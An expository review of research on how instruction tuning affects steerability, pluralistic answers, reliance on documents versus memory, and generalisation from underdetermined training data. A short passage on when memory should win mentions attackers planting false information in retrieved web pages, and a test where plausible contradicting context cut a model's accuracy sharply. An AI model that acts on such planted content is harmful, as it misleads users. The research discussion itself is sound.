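The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the source might plausibly produce. For later outputs it can also use the earlier ones, so training rewards it for narrowing its guess at the right speed. A fifth of the time, training omits the description. The model then has no basis for predicting the first output, so training leaves that output out of the loss.

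This loss favours predicted probabilities that match how often people give each answer. If 70% of a group answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while one that gives it a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. This advantage disappears if the model memorises each person's answers, so the researchers trained the base models for only one pass over the data.

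On held-out tasks from separate data sources, the spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in three comparisons, fell in two and didn't change in the rest. On free-text tasks, the tuned models matched the base models in 28 cases, did better in four and did worse in one. The method therefore keeps the base model's steerability and improves its confidence estimates, but seldom makes its best guess more accurate.

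Spectrum tuning improves on base models when the prompt has no examples. When asked 100 times for something with many valid answers, spectrum-tuned Gemma gave about 40 different valid ones, while the ordinary tuned version gave about six. Base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time. However, spectrum-tuned models were weaker at following instructions, often ignoring requests such as "in five words", and they generally scored below the ordinary tuned versions on general capability tests.

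Counting every output in the training loss made little difference to steerability. Counting only the first output, which is closest to ordinary instruction tuning, raised the held-out multiple-choice loss by 3%, and counting all tokens, including descriptions and inputs, raised it by 1%. The choice mattered more for matching a population's spread of answers, where counting only the last output made the match clearly worse. The starting weights also made only a small difference to steerability. The released tuned models had 2.62 times the multiple-choice loss of the spectrum-tuned ones, but spectrum tuning those same models on 39,000 sequences lowered the ratio to 1.08, which reversed most of the effect of ordinary tuning on their use of examples.

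### Describing a range of views and producing it

The viewpoint in a prompt often belongs to a group whose members disagree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agreed and worsened them where opinion was divided. The paper attributes this to two opposing effects of tuning, which helps a model do what the prompt asks but also concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers.

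Overall, large tuned models still did better than their base versions. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally popular, the tuned Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.61 and the base version 13.34. This seems to contradict Sorensen and colleagues, who found that tuned models were further than base models from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons, but the two groups used different methods. Sorensen and colleagues read the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible answers. Hu and colleagues read probabilities only for base models and had tuned models write out percentages, which they found worked much better for tuned models.

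*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o to predict Americans' answers to 100 Pew survey questions. When GPT-4o answered each question once for each of 100 invented respondents, the distance between its totals and the real results averaged 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it estimated the percentages in one reply, the distance was 0.22.

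They also told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls, yet it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. That description is weak evidence of knowledge because the prompt gave the percentages. The survey result is stronger evidence because GPT-4o had to supply its figures itself.

Jang and colleagues traced the narrowing through training with a set of similar sampling tasks. For OLMo-2, whose developers have released checkpoints from every stage, the average distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training with DPO and 0.442 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Additional pretraining did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. A version trained on trillions more tokens, mostly for coding, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base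 model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540. The researchers also added different fractions of the weight change from instruction tuning to the base Qwen model. Sampling got worse as the fraction increased, including when they added 125% of the change.

### Training a model towards one side

Comparing released models can't show which part of tuning caused a difference in behaviour, because developers change many things at once. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) therefore trained models on one narrow preference and measured what else changed.

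Earlier work often didn't distinguish default collapse from steerability loss. In default collapse, a model's answers concentrate on one view when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. In steerability loss, the model gets worse at taking another view when the prompt explicitly asks for it. For example, a model that recommends recipes with meat by default, but switches when the prompt says the user is vegan, has a narrow default but no steerability problem.

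The training questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and checked by research students. Each question has two reasonable options at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions: attitudes to hierarchy, individual versus group interests, uncertainty, competition versus care, long-term versus short-term goals, and indulgence versus restraint. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from preferences on Llama 3.1. They held out all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

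A test question counted as steerable only if the model chose the option matching each side when instructed to follow that side. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 fine-tuning runs. The last column gives results for a repair described below.

| Measure on held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
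| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text agreement with the requested side (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability had fallen to 27% by training step 48 of roughly 1,300 to 1,500. It was just as low on work and family questions as on new questions about the training topics, so the models had learned something broader than a set of answers.

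None of the training prompts told the model which side to take. Prompts with such an instruction were therefore out of distribution for the tuning data, and the masked loss did not constrain the model's responses to them. The new preference spread even to prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite, although a developer might have hoped it would apply only when the user expressed no preference.

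Steerability fell much less in free-text answers. When Llama answered in its own words instead of choosing between two options, instructions to take the untrained side still produced answers that leaned that way, averaging 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral, down from 6.28 before training. GPT-4.1 mini's free-text steerability stayed high until late in training. The near-total loss in the table therefore applies to two-option questions like the ones used in training, and a user chatting with these models would see a partial loss.

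Default collapse can occur without a loss of steerability. In the DPO runs, the models almost always chose the trained side, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. But steerability stayed above 80% with a strong penalty and fell below 25% with a weak one.

### How a small majority can become a fixed default

The reinforcement learning runs included a test of disagreement among the people whose preferences train the model. The researchers flipped some of the preferences at random, so that 75% or 55% of them favoured the trained side, and fitted a reward model to the result. The standard theory of KL-penalised training predicts how far the policy should then move. If answers $a$ and $b$ have starting probabilities $\pi_0(a)$ and $\pi_0(b)$, and $a$ earns more reward by an amount $\Delta$, the best policy satisfies

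$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, e^{\beta \Delta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker KL penalty. With $\beta = 50$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148. In the experiment's weakest-penalty setting, the 75% majority produced the trained answer by default on 93% of questions, about the same as unanimous preferences did. The 55% majority produced it on 70%.

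The link between training pressure and steerability is less clear in these runs. On two-option questions, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker, as expected. In free text, steerability depended on how long training lasted, and the models with strong penalties ended up among the least steerable. Some of them had also stopped answering properly. At $\beta = 10$, they gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, so comparing the letters covers only a small part of what the models would write.

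To prevent default collapse, Dierking and colleagues also propose that the developer set a target mix of views and that training penalise departures from it. In two preliminary runs, the model learned a rewarded preference on one dimension while its mix of views on another moved closer to the target. They have not yet shown that this method preserves steerability.

### Whether the model can't or won't

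A model that fails to take a requested view may be unable to identify the answer that expresses it, or may identify that answer and still give the other one. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side to the model and asked which of the two options matched it, without asking the model to adopt it. They counted a question as recognised if the model chose the matching option for both sides.

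Recognition of the requested view and steerability fell together during fine-tuning, and steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed. A smaller group of questions showed recognition without steering, the pattern expected from refusal. The researchers conclude that loss of steerability mostly comes with a failure to recognise the requested view.

However, the recognition test may not measure only knowledge. Before training, Llama passed the steering test on 88% of questions and the recognition test on 76%, so on at least 12% it followed both views without "recognising" them. After training, it passed the recognition test on 11%. A model that had forgotten which answer went with which view and was guessing would get both right on about a quarter of the questions. Llama's much lower score suggests that it kept choosing the trained side's option even when asked which option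 expressed the opposite view. It could still argue for the opposite view in its own words. A habit of picking one kind of answer in any two-option question would explain these results without any loss of knowledge.

A smaller experiment with survey questions also weakens the case for a link between steerability and recognition. The researchers trained Llama towards the majority positions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Both scores started low, so these questions may have been a poor test for this model.

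The evidence that steerability can be restored is stronger than the evidence for why it was lost. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models on recognition questions about the training scenarios, with both sides as correct answers. After a few steps, steerability on held-out questions rose from under 1% to over 90%, while the trained default mostly remained. Free-text steerability also recovered among the answers the judge accepted as valid (87% on average). The recovery was uneven, since one of the 12 models kept its default on only 35% of questions and another gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time. The recognition prompts were also worded much like the steering prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that the improvement may partly be transfer between similar tasks, so it doesn't show that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability.

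### Competing explanations

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the decline in steerability but leave them for others to test. Tuning may create very strong priors, it may involve too much training on tasks with a single right answer, or developers may have overfitted to particular benchmarks.

A model that updates its beliefs correctly needs more examples to overcome a stronger prior. Suppose each example in the prompt is twice as likely under an unusual view as under the default one. A model that starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the default will favour the unusual view after one example, and a model that starts at 99 to 1 will need seven. The flipped-label results fit this explanation, because Flan-PaLM learned well from examples when the labels were new and poorly when it had expectations about them. A model that had stopped using examples would have done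 poorly in both cases. But the explanation is incomplete, because it leaves open what kind of training makes the priors so strong.

Training on single right answers could explain why tuning makes models less steerable, but some results suggest that it isn't harmful in itself. Steerability collapsed in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues, where every question had one correct option. But when Sorensen and colleagues applied their method to 3,900 sequences of ordinary capability tasks, the loss on held-out multiple-choice steerability tasks was the same as with an equal number of sequences from their own collection, though the models' answers were less varied. Symbol tuning and recognition training also have one right answer to each prompt, and both made models respond better to context.

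In all three cases, the right answer depended on something else in the prompt, such as the examples or the description of a view, whereas in the one-sided training the same kind of answer was always right. The damage may come from training on prompts where the context never changes the answer, whether or not there is only one answer. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would be to add instructions to some of the one-sided training questions and vary how often those instructions reverse the correct option.

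Benchmark overfitting could explain why tuned models do well on capability tests and worse on unusual tasks, but the problem can also occur without it. Dierking and colleagues caused a severe loss with about 220 to 250 questions per dimension, none of them from a standard capability benchmark.

Their experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but commercial post-training is different. Developers' data mix many tasks and values, and often include prompts where a user or system message asks for a particular role or opinion. Such prompts give the model practice at changing its answer with the context, which the one-sided data lacked. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. They used short descriptions of one value at a time, whereas real users tend to reveal what they want gradually and care about several things at once.

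GPT-4.1 mini, one of the starting models, had already been through all of OpenAI's post-training, yet it was highly steerable on these questions before the experiment began. So post-training can leave that ability in place, at least for everyday decisions with a clearly stated view. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training had reduced steerability in other released models on a harder task, where the model had to infer the view from examples. Running both kinds of test on the OLMo-2 checkpoints would show whether ordinary post-training affects one ability more than the other, and at which stage.

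## When tuned models trust memory over documents in the prompt

A document in the prompt can contradict what a model learned in pretraining, much as flipped labels do. To test which source a model relies on, researchers write such a document and ask a question that the document answers. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) use a passage in which an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government then moves to Herat. They then ask for the capital of Afghanistan. A model that answers "Kabul" instead of "Herat" has relied on memory rather than the document.

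### Reliance on the document rises, then falls

One would expect instruction tuning to make models better at relying on documents in the prompt over memory, since many tuning examples include a text to work from. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three general tuning datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested them every 50 steps. The tests included 400 questions about invented world events, altered biographies of 500 real people, and requests to give a famous quotation the wrong ending, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

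Before tuning on TULU, Llama 2 7B gave the document's answer about 30% of the time. This rose to a peak of 60% during tuning, then fell to about 35%. On the world events alone, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The same rise and fall appeared across the datasets and model families. Meanwhile, the average score on four ordinary benchmarks kept improving. One was SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage contains the answer word for word. A developer who chose a checkpoint by these benchmarks would therefore pick one well past the peak.

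Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on the document still fell when they instructed the models to answer from the input context only. They added this instruction because someone who asks for the capital of Afghanistan may want the real one, whatever the passage claims. Tuning might also have taught the models more facts, so they removed the Alpaca examples that mention a country or its capital, about 5% of the total. Reliance on documents about capitals still rose and then fell.

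### Why training comes to reward recall

Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to a difference between tuning examples. Suppose a document mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has learned nothing about Emmy in training, so it needs the document. If the document is about Einstein instead, the model can get the answer from either the document or its memory.

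The masked loss treats these examples alike. In each one, it penalises the model for giving the word "violin" a low probability, given the document and the question, so remembering the answer lowers the loss just as well as reading it in the document.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the pressure can change during training. Let the model's score for the right answer be

$$s = w\,d + (1 - w)\,m$$

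where $d$ is the support from the document, $m$ is the support from memory, and $w$ is the weight the model gives to the document. If there is one rival answer with a score of zero, the right answer has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and each example pulls on $w$ with strength $(1 - p)(d - m)$. Let $d = 6$ and $m = 0$ for Emmy, and $d = 2$ and $m = 8$ for Einstein.

| Weight on the document | Pull from the Emmy example | Pull from the Einstein example |
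|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 towards the document | 0.01 towards memory |
| 0.9 | 0.03 towards the document | 0.41 towards memory |

At first, the Emmy example has a much higher loss and dominates the gradient, so the model learns to use documents. Once it does, that example has little loss left. The model could still become more confident about Einstein by relying on memory again, so the Einstein example now dominates. The two gradients cancel when the weight on the document is two thirds. If the Afghan passage supports Herat with a strength of 6 and memory supports Kabul with a strength of 8, the probability of "Herat" falls from 99% at a weight of 0.9 to 79% at two thirds.

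The explanation also has a gap, because in this calculation small training steps would raise $w$ from 0.3 to two thirds and hold it there, so it would never reach 0.9. Goyal and colleagues prove a reversal only for a single-layer transformer at some learning rate, where the first step raises attention to the document and the second lowers it. Large models have many weights that learn at different speeds, so they may overshoot for other reasons. Goyal and colleagues also prove that training can store the answers to examples like Emmy's in memory, which would make the document unnecessary for those examples too. But the peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, when the model had seen each example at most once, so memorising these answers can hardly have started the decline.

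The experimental evidence is stronger than the proof. Only about 30% of Alpaca examples include an input text, but tuning on those alone still reduced the model's reliance on the document, as did tuning on SQuAD. So training only on examples with documents didn't prevent the decline. Goyal and colleagues then removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the document. After that, reliance barely fell on Alpaca and didn't fall at all on SQuAD. They compared these runs with training on the full data. Removing a random 25% would have been a useful further control.

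The model can also stop needing the document partway through an answer, because during training it sees the correct earlier tokens of the response. If the document names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers, the first name in the answer reveals the country and the model can recall the other four, so most of the loss on that response rewards recall. Including the document's tokens in the loss too wouldn't directly reward the model for preferring the document to memory, though Goyal and colleagues didn't test this.

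### The chat template and finding text in the prompt

A tuned model can also fail to use a document that doesn't contradict its memory. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. The sentence was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They scored models by the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the answer, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

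Researchers compared the base and tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. With the chat template, six of the tuned versions scored below their base versions. Llama 2 13B fell from 98.9% to 91.5%, and the largest drop was from 100% to 84.7%. Without the template, these two tuned models scored 96.1% and 99.3%. The tuned models could still find the sentence, so the template's markers must have made them worse at using that ability.

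Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches a model to give less attention to text marked as the user's, because many training answers don't depend on it. In the attention component they examined, the share of attention going to user text fell when they added the template. But manually raising that share increased Llama 2 13B's recall only from 92.1% to 93.8% and slightly lowered the score on DROP, a reading test that also needs arithmetic. They accept that attention may not fully explain the bias.

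They also estimated how many tuning examples depend on the user's text by measuring how much attention a small tuned model gave that text while answering. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM met their chosen threshold. As a remedy, they add a special token to those instructions during tuning. A user can later add the same token to a request that depends on a document.

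With the token, SQuAD scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT gained the most on the hidden-sentence test, rising from 33.8% to 70.1%, but its MT-Bench conversation score dropped from 6.49 to 5.74. The token may also make the model reproduce other features of the selected examples, such as their style, and the researchers warn that this is more likely when few examples qualify.

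### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones don't all change in the same direction. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with prompts such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. The table shows how many percentage points the share of answers from memory changed with post-training.

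| Type of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All six types tested | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Post-training made Ministral-3 Instruct rely more on memory and made Qwen3 rely more on the prompt. These comparisons use finished models, so they can't show whether reliance on the prompt rose and fell during training. The prompts also didn't tell the models to believe the false statement. Phrasing mattered more than post-training, and rewording the question changed Qwen3-14B's share of answers from memory by up to 95 points. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the prompt.

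In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test using scientific papers. In each paper, they changed the fact that determined the answer to a question, updated later mentions of that fact and left the rest unchanged. They compared several ways of training the base version of Qwen3 4B, including on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers while a larger teacher model supplies better token probabilities at each step.

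| Training | Correct on original papers | Correct on edited papers | Kept the original answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Distillation, teacher shown the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

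The last column includes only questions the model had answered correctly on the original paper. Every ordinary kind of training improved answers on original papers and worsened them on edited ones, as in the 2024 experiments. The change from fine-tuning on answers alone was small and may be noise. Distillation had a clearer effect, which was larger where the base model already preferred the original answer without seeing the paper. The share of kept answers rose by about 5 points for the questions where that preference was weakest and by 20 where it was strongest.

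Questions about a document can hide this problem when the document agrees with what the model remembers. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious ones built from the same templates, so the structure and the questions match. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, which suggests that memory helped them with the factual ones.

### Training data that keeps models reading

If models learn to rely on memory because their training documents only confirm what they already know, the training data should include documents that contradict it. Xu and colleagues did this by pairing each question with two versions of a paper that support different answers, so a model that always gives the remembered answer gets one of the two wrong. Across two datasets and two model sizes, pairing recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy lost to distillation on edited papers, and kept at least 80%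 of the gain on original papers.

Showing the teacher the key passage worked better still and raised accuracy on both kinds of paper, so a model can learn to answer well without getting worse at reading. The student never saw this extra information. But someone has to mark the key passages in the training documents, which would be expensive for a general tuning set.

Goyal and colleagues had less success when they added questions with false documents to general tuning data. With additions equal to 10% of the original Alpaca data, the model relied more on altered biographies, which resembled the added examples. It didn't improve on altered quotations, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. The model learned to follow one kind of document in one kind of question, but this didn't carry over to an instruction that conflicted with memory in another way.

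The kind of training matters as well as the data. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, fine-tuned the tuned version of Qwen2.5 1.5B further and tested it with false documents. Among answers that matched either the document or the model's memory, 55.8% followed the document before the further training, 58.3% after fine-tuning without conflicts and 62.0% after fine-tuning mostly on conflicts. The run without conflicts therefore showed no sign of the 2024 decline, though it was short and started from a model that was already instruction-tuned.

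DPO on pairs that marked the document's answer as preferred raised the rate to 64.6%. On questions from the same collection as the training pairs, it raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%, so most of the improvement did not carry over to a differently built test of the same behaviour. Gupta and Gupta also found that they could make the starting model follow documents more often by adjusting its internal activity in a direction they had identified before training. At a strength that caused no serious side effects, this recovered 35% of DPO's gain, so DPO at least partly strengthened an existing tendency.

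Preference data can introduce its own bias. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning made models' use of a document depend on surface features, such as how many words it shares with the question. DPO could reduce this dependence, but strengthened it in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model whose preference data paired the preferred answers with documents that overlapped more with the question.

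Training a model to use documents can weaken its other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned the chat model Vicuna 7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model's answers became more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following scores dropped by 37.9%, and shorter answers didn't account for all of the loss. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models tuned with supporting texts relied on them more and stored less knowledge. Such a model is a good choice for a system that always retrieves documents, but less so for one that answers questions without them.

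### When memory should win

If a user asks what a document claims, the model should answer from the document, even if the claim is false, but if the user asks what is true, the model should treat the document only as evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues give one example where the model should accept such evidence and one where it shouldn't. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final learned that Argentina are the champions, and should change its answer when the prompt includes a report of Spain's win. But it should reject false information that an attacker has planted in a web page it retrieves.

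A model that always followed the prompt would fail the second case, and recent models can fail it badly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a test in which Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 questions that called for knowledge from its training. The model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible information that contradicted what it had learned in training. A model could score well on the Herat test and still have this weakness, and training aimed only at that test could make it worse. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise warns that encouraging a model to rely on its context can do harm when the task calls for memory.

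Training a model to follow the prompt in some cases and rely on memory in others has proved difficult. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested questions that combine a false premise with facts the model must recall. Some models ignored the premise, while others followed it so closely that they stopped using relevant knowledge. Simple fine-tuning led to shortcuts or damaged the model's stored knowledge.

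*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote talk, reports that documents were less likely to change a model's answer when the fact was disputed or was one that changes over time, such as who holds an office. This was the most consistent predictor of a document's failure, more so than how well known the fact was. Models should accept corrections more readily for changing facts than for fixed ones, because their memory of changing facts is the most likely to be out of date.

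## Why the training examples do not determine behaviour on new prompts

When a document contains the same answer a model has already learned, the model gives the same response whether it reads the document or recalls the answer. Training on such examples therefore can't determine what the model will do when the document and the learned answer conflict. Many other training sets have the same problem, because two or more rules fit every example equally well but give different answers on other prompts. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

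### One card game, two rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) introduced General Points, a card game that illustrates the problem. The model gets four cards and has to combine their values into an expression that equals 24, using each card once. The prompt states how much the jack, queen and king are worth, and in training they are always worth 10.

A model could learn to use the values stated in the prompt or to count every face card as 10. Suppose it gets a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2.

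| Values stated in the prompt | Answer if the model uses the stated values | Answer if the model always uses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 10 (training) | 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 | 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 |
| They count as 11, 12 and 13 (test) | 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 | 10 + 8 + 4 + 2, which is wrong |

Always using 10 and using the value stated in the prompt give the same loss on the training prompts, and adding a million more hands with the same instruction wouldn't change that. Only a prompt that states a different value can distinguish the two rules. A model that always uses 10 can also play hands it has never seen, so it has generalised from its training data, but with a rule the developer didn't intend.

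### Learning what an answer looks like

In an early study, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. In one version of the data, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to the list of allowed labels and removed the definitions of most other tasks entirely. A model trained and tested with these reduced definitions did almost as well on new tasks as one that had the full definitions.

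Another version kept the definitions but used a misleading worked example in each prompt. The input and output were of the right kind, but the output was wrong for that input. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained on misleading examples did about as well as models trained on correct ones. With 200, models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng suggest that the models had mainly learned the format of the answers. After tuning on one instance per task, the models gave allowed labels in 97% of classification answers, up from 27%, and their accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%. Picking an allowed label at random gave 42.6% accuracy, so this whole gain could have come from learning which answers were allowed. Training on 200 instances per task raised accuracy to 52%, which random guessing among the allowed labels can't explain.

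Formats can also distort comparisons between models. The older model T0 gave an allowed label only 65% of the time on these tasks and scored 34.0%, worse than random guessing. When the researchers restricted T0 and the T5 model to the allowed labels, T0's score rose to 51.3% and overtook T5's, which was 47.1%.

The experiment with stripped definitions doesn't show that models ignore full ones, because the models were given the same kind of definition in training and at test time. It therefore didn't test what happens when a model loses information it has learned to use. Kung and Peng did test this with Alpaca 7B, which had been tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Stripping the definitions from its test prompts lowered its text generation score from 44.4 to 34.8, but its classification accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. Alpaca seems to have used the definitions for generation but needed little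 more than a list of labels for classification.

### Measuring many shifts at once

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for the same problem in 69 pairs of datasets. For each pair, they fine-tuned a reward model on the first dataset to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better, and tested it on the second. Their largest model was LLaMA 30B. To allow for tasks that were simply too hard for the model, they used a measure called elicitation:

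$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the first dataset}}{\text{accuracy after training on the second dataset}}$$

The reward models did well on pairs where the training and test data were simply very different. Models trained on Python programming reached 87% elicitation on questions about US history, and models trained on ordinary Python reached 96% on a version of the language with altered syntax.

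Other pairs separated instruction-following from something that usually accompanies it. In a simplified example from the paper, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but the prompt includes an offer of $100 for a reply in capitals. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply that broke the instruction when prompts offered such rewards. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones. The models that had done well on the very different datasets made these mistakes too, so their success there hadn't come from learning to judge whether a response follows instructions.

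It is less clear what the trained models had learned. Clymer and colleagues compared them with a much simpler method, which picks the response that the untuned model gives a higher probability. After training, LLaMA 30B chose the same response as this method on 70% of the test examples, but the correct response on only 66%.

The models may have learned to use probability as a cue, because the better response in training was usually also the more probable one. If so, they should have relied on it more after training on datasets where it worked well, but the correlation was only 0.2. The researchers also suggest that tuning may pick up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

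Larger models did better on the very different datasets but, on average, no better on the datasets designed to expose a wrong rule. The researchers collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and tried seven methods on it. The best method used a direction in the model's internal activity, and it performed at about chance level or worse on six of the pairs. These results come from reward models, which only rank responses, and a model that writes its own responses might choose between rules differently.

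### Training that fits two behaviours

In *How do LLMs generalize*, an Alignment Forum post, Dylan Xu, Alek Westover and colleagues tested how language models behave on new prompts when their training fits two different behaviours. They started with a model that already followed a given instruction, usually a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and trained it on prompts where the instruction always asked for the same thing.

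For example, each training prompt included an instruction to respond in the language given by a tag, and the tag was always English. GPT-4o mini wrote the target answers, also in English. Before training, the model already answered these prompts in English at least 95% of the time, so it had little to learn about which language to use. Yet after training, it also answered in English when the tag was Spanish.

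The table shows how much the result depended on the details.

| Training prompts | Test prompt | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tag is always English | Tag is Spanish | Answers in English |
| Tag is always Spanish | Tag is English | Follows the tag |
| Tag is English, French or German | Tag is Spanish | Follows the tag |
| Tag is English, British English or Scottish English | Tag is Spanish | Answers in some form of English |
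| Asks the model to mention plants | Asks it to mention animals | Keeps mentioning plants |
| Asks the model to mention elephants | Asks it to mention cats | Mentions cats |

The teacher, GPT-4o mini, would also have followed a Spanish tag, so the model can't have copied its new behaviour from the teacher. Dylan Xu and colleagues also ruled out a general loss of ability from training by counting a change only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU score. They later repeated the analysis with harder tests of reasoning and instruction-following.

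Models were especially likely to adopt the fixed behaviour when the prompt contained a condition whose outcome never changed in training. One prompt was an instruction to write like a seven-year-old if x was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise. In training, x was always below 0.9. Models trained on such prompts almost always ended up ignoring x. They were much less likely to adopt the fixed behaviour when the researchers removed the condition and asked for one style in training and the other at test time.

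Adding general instruction-following data didn't prevent this, even when it made up 90% of the training set. That data contained many instructions, but none of it penalised ignoring this one. Larger Qwen models were also more likely to change than smaller ones, although the researchers had expected size to make the original behaviour more robust.

They considered several explanations. One starts from weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose a model's output is

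$$\hat{y} = a x + b z$$

where $x$ is the question and $z$ is a flag that is always 0 in training. The weight $b$ then has no effect on the loss, so weight decay shrinks it without resistance. If each step removes 0.1% of it, about 37% is left after 1,000 steps. When $z$ becomes 1 at test time, the flag has lost most of its influence. But the same process should wear away every ability that the training data doesn't use, and most of the models' other abilities survived.

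Another explanation is that ignoring the tag slightly lowers the loss. A model that reads the tag might still give a little probability to the wrong language, which a model that always writes English would avoid. This could explain some of the results with GPT-4o mini's answers, but not why some models also changed when they trained on their own answers, which already matched their predictions. The researchers suspect that no simple theory will predict every case. They also chose their settings by hand, so the results can't show how common the problem is in ordinary tuning.

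### The case against supervised fine-tuning

This problem would matter less if another training method reliably led models to learn the intended rule. Chu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning generalises, while supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise. They gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that checkpoint with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power for each.

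The experiments used the card game and a navigation task in which the model follows directions through city streets. In training, the model gave its moves as compass directions, but at test time it had to use relative ones, such as left and right. Both tasks had a version in text and one with images. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps taken correctly under the new rule.

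| Task | Shared starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

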